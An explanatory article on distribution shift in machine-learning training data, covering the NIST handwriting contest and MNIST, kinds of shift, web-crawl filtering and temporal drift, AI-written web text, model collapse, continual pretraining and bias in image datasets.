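# Distribution shift in the training data of large models, and learning relations that stay stable

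## Training on a sample: what distribution shift means

Machine learning models learn from a sample of possible examples, such as the handwriting of certain people, part of the text on the web, or the situations one robot encountered. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different examples appear in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model is later used on. Accuracy often falls after a shift, sometimes by a lot, and testing on more data from the old distribution doesn't reveal the drop. Distribution shift is a constant problem for large models because their training data depends on crawlers, filters and dates, all of which keep changing.

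### The NIST handwriting contest

Handwriting recognition ran into distribution shift early. The US Census Bureau had heard for decades that machines would soon read handwritten forms, and in the late 1980s it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help test that claim. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the resulting contest. Entrants received a disc of training characters written by 2,100 Census field workers. They later received a test disc of characters written by 500 high school students, who had filled in the forms as a short exercise in class.

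*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that many competitors had error rates below 1% on validation sets of training digits that they had held back for checking, but did much worse on the official test. Only about half of the systems had an error rate under 5% on the test digits. A person who classified 10,000 of the digits got 1.57% wrong, so most of them were legible.

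NIST ran its own comparison with a single classifier, because a contest between dozens of different systems can't show how much of the gap came from the data. After training on digits from 450 Census workers, the classifier misread 1.7% of the digits of other Census workers and 6.8% of the students' digits. After training on students, it misread 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the Census workers'. So the students' handwriting covered most of the variation in the Census workers' handwriting, but not the other way around. The added variety did reduce accuracy on Census digits, where the classifier made about twice as many errors after training on students as it did after training on Census workers.

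Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several causes. The workers who chose to return the form were probably more motivated than the students, who had to fill it in. Students also crossed their sevens far more often, and when Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data, its error fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. Software may have contributed to the shift too. NIST used one program to cut the Census forms into single characters and another for the student forms, and the Census program failed on a much larger share of characters. If it failed on the messiest ones, the training set that entrants received was missing them.

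LeCun and colleagues, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, responded by remixing the data. They put digits from half of the student writers into a new training set and digits from the other half into a new test set, then added Census digits to bring each set to 60,000 images. The result was MNIST, or "modified NIST", which many researchers later used to test their methods. According to Yadav and Bottou (2019), who reconstructed the lost procedure in *Cold Case*, the aim was to have similarly distributed training and test sets. The published test set has only 10,000 images, half from each group, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets.

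The remix made MNIST a fair test of learning methods, but it did not help a recogniser that has only Census digits to learn from and must read students' forms. It also merged the two populations without preserving the record of who wrote which digit, as Wagstaff (2025) notes in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. That record was missing until Yadav and Bottou matched the images to their sources.

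### What training minimises, and what that guarantees

Some notation makes the failure precise. Let X be the input, here an image, and Y the target, here the digit the writer meant. The distribution P(X,Y) gives each combination of input and target its probability. A model f turns X into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ scores how wrong the prediction is. The expected risk of f is its average loss over everything that P can produce:

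R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where E is the average under P(X,Y).

Nobody can compute this directly, since nobody knows P. A developer has n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and the usual procedure is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on those:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), treats as the classical framework. If the loss is 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. NIST's 1.7% and 6.8% therefore estimate the risk for the same kind of model, trained the same way, under two different distributions.

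Language models fit the same scheme. The input X is the text so far, the target Y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the positions in the corpus. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, lowering this average makes the corpus more probable under the model. The procedure needs no human labels, but it is still ERM, and P is now the distribution of text left after collection and filtering.

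Cho (2024) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that learning with this loss means recovering the true P(Y|X), the probabilities of the targets given the input, for inputs that are probable in the training data. The loss barely constrains the model's predictions for inputs that rarely occur in that data, which are called out of distribution.

The classical theory also assumes that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. The average loss on a held-out set is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples. Under some further conditions on the class of models, the model that minimises the average training loss also comes close to the lowest expected risk in that class as n grows. The first guarantee held for the NIST entrants, whose validation scores were decent estimates of how well their systems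 would read handwriting from more Census workers.

The assumption covers only P, so more data from P narrows the uncertainty about R under P but not under a second distribution Q. The guarantee also fails when predictions affect later data. In Cho's example, a trader acts on a stock forecast, and the next stock the trader considers depends on how that trade went, so the draws are no longer independent. With language models, the other half of the assumption, that all draws come from the same distribution, routinely fails. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that developers train these models on old web scrapes and people then use them on text that is often newer than anything in the scrape.

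### Three kinds of shift

One can split a joint distribution into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the usual classification, which groups shifts by the factor that changes. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of neat digits and 10% of sloppy ones. If 95% of the training population writes neatly, its error there is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. In a population where 40% write neatly, the error is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. The classifier and the correct label for each image are the same in both populations, but the error is higher in the second because sloppy digits are more common.

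**Label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. Cho's case is a COVID-19 diagnosis model that learned in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, and that a clinic still uses in the winter of 2024. Say 80% of infected people cough and 10% of the others do. At a prevalence of 20%, the probability that a coughing patient has the disease is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 67%.

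At a prevalence of 2% the same formula gives 14%. A model that still outputs 67% overstates the risk almost fivefold, even though the disease causes coughs at the same rate as before. The developer can correct this by replacing the old P(Y) with a new estimate from surveys and rapid tests, without retraining the rest of the model.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X). In some countries people write the numeral 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a 7 to people elsewhere. Suppose this shape is equally common in two countries, but it means 7 in 95% of cases in the first and only 30% in the second. A classifier that always labels the shape 7 is wrong 5% of the time in the first country and 70% of the time in the second. Training on another million images from the first country would not reduce the error rate in the second.

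Real shifts are rarely this simple, and they don't always reduce accuracy. Wagstaff assembled handwritten ZIP Codes from NIST digits, using one person's handwriting for each code. A standard classifier (a support vector machine) trained on MNIST misread 2.1% of single digits. If errors occurred independently at that rate, it would misread 9.9% of five-digit codes, but it misread only 7.0%. Wagstaff thinks this is likely due in part to ZIP Codes containing the ten digits in different proportions from MNIST. Errors are probably also concentrated in the codes of a few people with bad handwriting, which would affect fewer codes than the same number of errors spread evenly.

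### No relation is safe from every change

No relation between X and Y is immune to all shifts. Cho gives a short argument for the case of two possible targets, 0 and 1. Whatever P(Y|X) the training data follow, a new distribution can reverse it. For example, where the target was 1 with probability 0.9, it is now 1 with probability 0.1. On such inputs, the average log loss of a model that learned the original relation perfectly rises from about 0.33 to 2.08. A model that learned nothing and always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 under both distributions, so better learning leads to worse results under this particular shift.

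Although nobody expects the world to flip in this way, the argument shows that a claim of stability has no content until we specify which changes it covers. One option is to allow only distributions within some distance of the original. Cho prefers to describe which part of the process behind the data changes, which requires four terms.

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a year or a website. The Census forms and the student forms were two environments.

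A *mechanism* is the process that produces a quantity from its direct causes. Cho writes it as an assignment, v ← f(causes of v, noise), to show that it runs one way. For example, pushing a book changes its position on the desk, but moving the book does not change the push. In the COVID-19 example, infection produces the cough, so P(X|Y) reflects a mechanism, and it stayed the same while P(Y|X) changed. A new variant of the virus that caused less coughing would change the mechanism too, so swapping in a new P(Y) would no longer be enough to correct for the shift.

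A *spurious correlation* is a relation that helps prediction in the training data but changes or vanishes in other environments. Cho suggests that in forest photographs, a branch near the bottom of the frame is a good sign that the picture shows a bird, because photographers centre the bird and birds sit on branches. Indoors, where birds sit in cages, looking for a branch doesn't help to predict whether the picture shows a bird.

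An *invariant relation* stays the same across a stated set of environments. In this case, the link between a bird's appearance and the label "bird" should be invariant. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) defines this formally. Let Φ(X) be the features a model extracts from the input. The relation is invariant if the average of Y at any given value of Φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value occurs. Checking this requires knowing which environment each example came from, and the MNIST remix discarded that information.

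### The claim and its rival

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *The Invariance Principle*, argues that machines should learn such relations. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book's axiom is "frame your problem so its answer matches across circumstances", and systems fail when spurious correlations change because the field habitually minimises average training error. Bernhard Schölkopf, Léon Bottou and colleagues have argued similarly, on the ground that causal mechanisms tend to persist when other things change. The rival view is that enough varied data make a special search for stability unnecessary. Relying on a quirk of one source raises a model's training loss on all the others, so plain ERM should produce a model that discounts the quirk, and the wider the collection, the fewer conditions remain out of distribution. NIST's contest gives this view some early support, since systems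 trained only on the Census digits generally did worse than those trained on broader or different collections. It is less clear how much variety helps with a change that no collector has sampled.

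## How web text is collected and how it changes

Most of the text that large language models learn from comes from the web. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl roughly once a month. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages and collects the links on them, gathered 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl.

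Several steps lie between a web page and a training set, and each one changes how often a model sees that page. Let P_web(x) be the share of page x on the web, and let s(x) be the average number of copies of x that reach the training set. Then

P_train(x) is proportional to P_web(x) · s(x).

Halving s(x) for every page would not change the training distribution, but in practice s(x) depends on the kind of page. The distribution therefore shifts both when people start to write differently and when a collector changes a setting.

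### From a page to a training set

No crawler can fetch every page, so Common Crawl must choose which addresses to try. In spring 2017 it ranked hosts (web server names such as en.wikipedia.org) by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when short chains of links lead to a host from many others. It then added 390 million addresses within two links of the home pages of the top 16 million hosts. It drew another 160 million at random from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish for crawlers. A page on a site that no other site linked to had little chance of being collected.

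These choices keep changing. About 56% of the addresses in that crawl had also been in the previous month's, but by October 2017 the overlap between successive crawls had fallen to 3% (Sebastian, 2017). Pooling Common Crawl's early 2017 crawls therefore produces far more repeated pages than pooling those from late 2017. The number of hosts also varies. It was 45.2 million in the November 2025 crawl (Common Crawl, 2025) and 40.8 million in the June 2026 crawl (Common Crawl, 2026).

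Even a very wide crawl misses some pages. A site can require a login, or its owner can use a file called robots.txt to list addresses that crawlers should not visit. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that such barriers exclude many of the major social media platforms, even where anyone can read the posts. Sites with paywalls are probably underrepresented too, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Suppose that newspapers and advertising sites each supply 10% of a crawl, and then half of the newspapers block the crawler. In the next crawl, advertising pages will outnumber newspaper pages two to one, even though neither group has changed what it publishes.

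Common Crawl cut off each downloaded file at 1 MiB until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB, according to an erratum attached to its *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017), so the longest documents became longer that month. An extraction program then tries to keep the main text and discard menus, footers and code. Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters of main text, which only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures from 2019 to 2026 had. A rule like this removes login screens, but it also removes most posts and reviews that have their own page.

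Deduplication comes next, because crawlers collect the same text many times. For FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, the developers compared documents by their runs of five words, grouped the near-duplicates and kept one document from each group. They did this within each crawl but not across crawls. According to Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, this was because removing duplicates across all crawls left text with more adverts and incoherent keyword lists, and models trained on it did worse. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus dozens of times, compared with once for a page that disappears after a month. In the FineWeb crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30–40% of the addresses were new to Common Crawl.

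Quality filters remove much more. Simple rules drop pages with signs of spam or broken text, and many developers add a classifier to score each document. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that such a classifier rated as educational. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. The amount of text kept depends heavily on the minimum score. Öncel and colleagues got 40 billion tokens from recent crawls with a minimum of 3.5, and 6 billion with a minimum of 4. The stricter selection has few shopping pages and little entertainment, so much ordinary web writing is out of distribution for a model trained on it.

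The last choice is how much of each source to use. If source k has distribution P_k, the developer sets weights w_k that add up to 1, and the training distribution is

P_train = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K.

If code makes up 1% of the available text but is weighted to make up 20% of the training mixture, each piece of code appears in training about 25 times as often as each piece of other text. Developers also change the weights during training. Thomas and colleagues cite OLMo 3 and Qwen3, two families of open models whose developers raised the share of science and mathematics in the late stages.

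### How crawled text drifts from year to year

Thomas and colleagues measured how the output of these steps changes over time. They compared three corpora made from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022), and Nemotron-CC (ending in 2024). Each corpus was filtered differently by a different team, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one team's filter.

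Documents grew longer in all three corpora, and compression software could shrink them further, which means that their text became more repetitive or predictable. The proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved further from their 2013 values nearly every year, and so did the mix of topics. To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and found that the distance from the 2013 average also grew almost every year. Over about a decade, the drift within one corpus became about as large as the 2013 distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC.

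The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. The likely cause is that in January Common Crawl added every accessible address within two links of the million most popular domains, as ranked by the web traffic company Alexa, since the average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline barely moved. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) also found in *TiC-LM* that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages in their crawl data dropped steeply in 2017. Most of the sudden change in these corpora was therefore probably due to where the crawler went rather than to a change in what people write online.

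Drift in such statistics need not hurt a model, so Thomas and colleagues trained one model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus. Every model saw about 8.2 billion tokens. Let L(s,t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Some years are harder to predict than others, so the researchers subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

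As an example with invented numbers, if the 2015 model has a loss of 3.30 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.20 on the same text, the excess loss is 0.10. This means that the 2015 model gives the actual next token about 10% less probability than the 2020 model does, as a geometric average.

Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. A model trained on an earlier year did worse on a later year than the later model did on the earlier one. This is probably partly because a crawl from 2020 still contains many pages from 2015, whereas a crawl from 2015 contains nothing from 2020. The NIST digits had a similar asymmetry. For language models, the harder direction, from earlier to later, is the one that matters, because people use a model after its training data were collected.

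Li and colleagues updated a 3-billion-parameter model month by month and compared its loss with that of a reference model trained on all the months together. The updated model's loss was higher by 0.027 on the month it had just been trained on, 0.072 on earlier months and 0.161 on later months.

Benchmark scores also drift. Thomas and colleagues sorted the questions in 12 benchmarks by date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were less accurate on newer questions in a test of which paper a scientific passage cites, and more accurate on newer questions about news articles. The models did not change, so the differences came from the questions. Averaging over all years hides this drift. Across 19 open models and model variants, the average of all past years differed from the next year's score by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the most recent year alone. Relying on old results can also lead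 to choosing the wrong model. On a task of sorting arXiv papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest long-run average in all 11 years tested, but a version of Qwen3-32B was the best in 10 of them.

Training on newer data often gives better results on text from the near future. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on the last five years of FineWeb with models trained on everything up to the same date. The recent data usually gave a lower loss on the next year's web text and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference on arXiv papers. Testing on the latest year of the target text identified the better training set in 97% of cases. For web text, a five-year-old test did so in 51% of cases, which is about chance.

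### How much of the web is written by AI

Language models have been changing web text since late 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and words and phrases typical of language models soon became more common in FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Three studies from 2026 estimate how much of the web is now AI-written or AI-edited, and their figures look inconsistent at first.

Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and estimate that 24% of eligible pages in August 2026 contained AI text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026) found signs of AI text in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive and put the share at roughly 35% by mid-2025.

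| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled in August 2026, all languages, at least 500 characters of main text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Crawled in July 2026, English | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published by mid-2025, English, with a paragraph of at least 100 words | about 35% |

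The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues differ because of the age of the pages. A crawl fetches old pages along with new ones, and nobody could have written a page from 2015 with ChatGPT. The 35% figure is less certain than the 10% figure because, as Pew Research Center points out, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and these aren't a random sample. The 35% figure does agree with the one from Dolezal and colleagues, who used a different archive.

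The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Language makes it wider, because AI text is more common on English pages, so the proper comparison is between 10% and 32.8%. Both teams used the same open detector, made by the company Pangram, but only Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. If a detector catches a share a of AI pages and wrongly flags a share b of human ones, and it flags a share q overall, the true share is

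θ = (q − b) / (a − b).

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with error rates that depend on the kind of page. They estimated b from crawls made before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake, and a from collections of known AI text. The detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text. In Pew's data, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the 72.5% rate also holds for that data, the corrected figure is (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1), or 12.6%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

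Page length probably accounts for more of the difference. Pew doesn't mention a minimum length in describing its sample, whereas Visokay and colleagues excluded 42% of captures for having too little text. If the same share of English captures was excluded, and those pages contained no AI text, 32.8% of the eligible pages would be about 19% of all English pages, which is still above Pew's 12.6%. The remaining difference may come from the teams' detector thresholds and text extraction methods, but neither team tested this.

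The estimate of 24% is also less certain than its stated margin (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. The detector caught only 36% of AI writing in the one non-English collection available for testing, which contains output from 2023 models. The correction for non-English text is therefore large and based on little evidence. The second detector that Visokay and colleagues used was barely better than chance on the crawled pages. The upward trend is much more certain, since all three studies found it.

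AI text is unevenly spread across the web, so the earlier choices about coverage and filtering affect how much of it ends up in the training data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share is 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most central ones, and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. A wider crawl therefore brings in more AI text, and a filter that favours educational sites probably removes some. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

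### Training on the output of earlier models

Recent web crawls include text written by earlier models, which is one way models influence their own later training data. Researchers call the damage this can do over several generations "model collapse". A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) can illustrate how it happens.

Draw n samples x₁, …, xₙ from a Gaussian with variance σ², and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is

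σ̂² = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²].

The samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the expected value of this variance estimate is too small, at σ² · (n − 1)/n. If we draw n new samples from the fitted Gaussian, fit again, and repeat, each round multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. A few runs that keep a high variance pull this average up, and the typical run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the average, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run.

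Rare items disappear in a related way. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 independent draws about 37% of the time. If the next model copies the observed frequencies, it gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed a similar decline in a language model. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real text and lost its rarer content. When the researchers instead kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

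The Gaussian behaves in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new draws from the original distribution. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of the original, because the real samples keep moving the fit back toward the original distribution. Keeping all earlier data works even better. If each round adds 100 model samples to the existing data and refits to the full set, round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100 · (k+1)²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 99% of the first fit's variance.

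In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved for linear regression that the error keeps growing when each generation's data replaces the last, but stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulates. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern. However, an error that stops growing can still be higher than before. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analysed regression on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data and found that even a small synthetic share can leave an error that adding more of the same mixture doesn't remove.

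The web is more like the case where new text accumulates alongside old text than the case where it replaces it, since old pages stay online and most crawled text is still human. People also choose which AI outputs to publish, and often edit them. But the AI share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, according to Visokay and colleagues, so the human majority is shrinking. Total collapse looks unlikely while developers keep their older crawls. A gradual loss of variety is more plausible. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages are more similar to one another, which is consistent with such a loss, but they did not measure the models trained on those pages. They also consider it an open question whether training on text from many different models is as harmful as training a model on its own output.

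### Updating a model with newer text

Retraining from scratch on fresh data is the most direct and most expensive remedy for drift. In continual pretraining, the developer trains an existing model further on newer text. This costs less, but the model may forget what it learned from the older text.

Li and colleagues tested this on 114 crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the first crawl, then updated them on each later crawl in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the data available up to its cutoff.

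When the updates used only new text, the model learned each month well but forgot earlier ones. Its loss on past months was 0.082 above that of the reference model trained on everything. Replay, mixing old text into each update, nearly removed this gap. With half of each update taken from earlier months and a learning rate that declined over the years, the loss on past months was 0.002 below the reference model's. The retrained series did about as well on past months (0.003 below) but worse on current months, and it used 2.6 times as much computation.

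More replay isn't always better. Li and colleagues also tried giving every month seen so far an equal share, which left less than 1% of the last update for new text. The model remembered the past but learned current months poorly. The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It hurt on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Replay preserves old text whether or not it is still accurate, unlike methods for finding relations that hold in every period.

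Öncel and colleagues found a milder trade-off. They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled after each model's cutoff, the date at which its original training data ended. They then asked questions based on daily news and scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving each answer option equal weight. The average score rose by 0.043 for events after the cutoff and by 0.027 for events before it. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.09 for OLMo2-7B to a slight loss for Llama-3.2-1B. Repeating the training for two of the models changed their scores on later events by 0.012 and 0.015, so the smallest differences mean little.

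These averages combine many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, 26% of OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 newly wrong ones. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since a model that guesses twice on a true-or-false question goes from right to wrong a quarter of the time. On multiple-choice questions, where guesses succeed less often, 7.8% of the same model's answers changed from wrong to right and 5.7% from right to wrong.

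Öncel and colleagues attribute the good retention to repeat visits. Most of the addresses in a new crawl have been crawled before, so training on it also replays old pages. Repeat visits can't be the whole explanation, because the crawls that Li and colleagues used also contained them, and the models trained on them still forgot. But the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues scored every token of old crawls, including styles and page formats that have since disappeared. When they scored only the names in Wikipedia passages whose facts had not changed, models trained without replay stayed competitive, and performance often peaked years after the corresponding crawl. Facts that people keep writing about stay in the training distribution even after the wording and layout of old pages drop out.

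## How image collections are selected

Images reach a training set through most of the same steps as web text, but selection starts earlier, when someone takes the picture. Photographers favour well-lit, well-focused shots with the subject in the centre, as Beery, Van Horn and Perona note in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). People then upload only some of their pictures, collectors find some of those through search terms or captions, and filters and human labellers discard many of those.

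### What people photograph, and where

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compares three collections used to train large image models. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with little filtering. CC has 12 million images with captions from web pages, and DataComp has about a billion from Common Crawl. YFCC contains many outdoor scenes and groups of people because Flickr users like to share them. CC and DataComp have more products, logos and other graphics because many web images are advertisements or professional designs.

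DataComp images also show the fewest different objects. Zeng and colleagues think this is because its developers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, an older labelled collection in which most pictures show a single object. The developers also kept images that scored well with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches its caption. This probably favoured images with words in them.

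The images are also spread unevenly across countries. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to find place names in English captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and beaches. They studied CC, DataComp and Re-LAION, another collection made from Common Crawl. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the images they could locate, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. The number of images from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP. In Re-LAION, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

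Caption language explains part of the uneven geographic coverage. South America accounted for 26.4% of Spanish captions, so keeping only English captions also changes the mix of continents. More pictures of a country don't always mean more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

These percentages exclude more than half of the images because their captions named no place. The excluded share was 83% for kitchen captions in Re-LAION but only 20% for flag captions. Nobody knows whether the excluded kitchen images have the same geographic distribution as the included ones.

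### Guessing which dataset an image came from

If two image collections were both random samples of the visual world, no one could tell which one a new image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with a task called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing.

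Some differences between the datasets were expected because they had different purposes. But when Torralba and Efros cropped out just the cars from five datasets, a classifier still identified the source dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe.

These differences affected ordinary recognition too. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six datasets and scored them by average precision, which is high when pictures with cars rank above pictures without them. Classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros attribute the drop to the choice of scenes and camera angles, inconsistent labels, and the choice of negative examples. A classifier learns what a car is partly from pictures without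 cars, and each dataset contains only a tiny sample of all such possible pictures.

Thirteen years later, Liu and He repeated the test with much larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). They trained a neural network on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake datasets. When trained to tell these apart, the network could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

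For two collections of equal weight with distributions P and Q, the best possible accuracy at this game is

½ + ½ · TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images. High accuracy on new images therefore proves that the distributions differ, but it doesn't reveal how, or whether the difference matters for recognising objects.

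Later work tried to find out what the classifier uses. Zeng and colleagues removed some of the information from each image and trained a new classifier on what was left. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that the classifier uses image size. Typical image size differs between the original collections, and resizing images to a standard size leaves faint traces.

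| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Long captions written by a model | 66.1% | Zeng and colleagues |
| One average colour per image | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then enlarged | 68.4–71.6% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
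| Only the difference made by resizing | 88.5–89.4% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

The best evidence for the size explanation comes from images with no content. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them as input to three classifiers trained on the real collections. At 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a resized image from the original also leaves object outlines.

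Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than Liu and He's result suggests. When they sorted images into three groups by visual content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. But this method groups images by whatever varies most among them, which need not be what varies between datasets. The caption result is hard to explain without real differences in content, since captions carry almost no trace of image resizing. The classifiers probably used both content and traces of resizing.

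Liu and He also tested whether the differences matter for learning. They trained a model without labels on each of six collections and measured its loss on all six. On every collection, the model trained on that collection had the lowest loss. A model trained on an equal mix, with the same total number of images, had the best average loss (1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single-collection model), but it did worse on each collection than the model trained only on that collection. The NIST digits showed a similar trade-off between variety and a close match to the test data.

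### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Even a careful attempt to repeat a selection procedure can produce a different distribution. ImageNet's creators searched Flickr and other sites for each of their categories, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the correct images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated this procedure to make a new test set of 10,000 images, using Flickr photos from a similar period and giving workers nearly the same instructions and the same grids of 48 pictures.

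Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images, because the newest models should then have lost their lead on the new images.

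The workers' choices mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images and removed the mislabelled images by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
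| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

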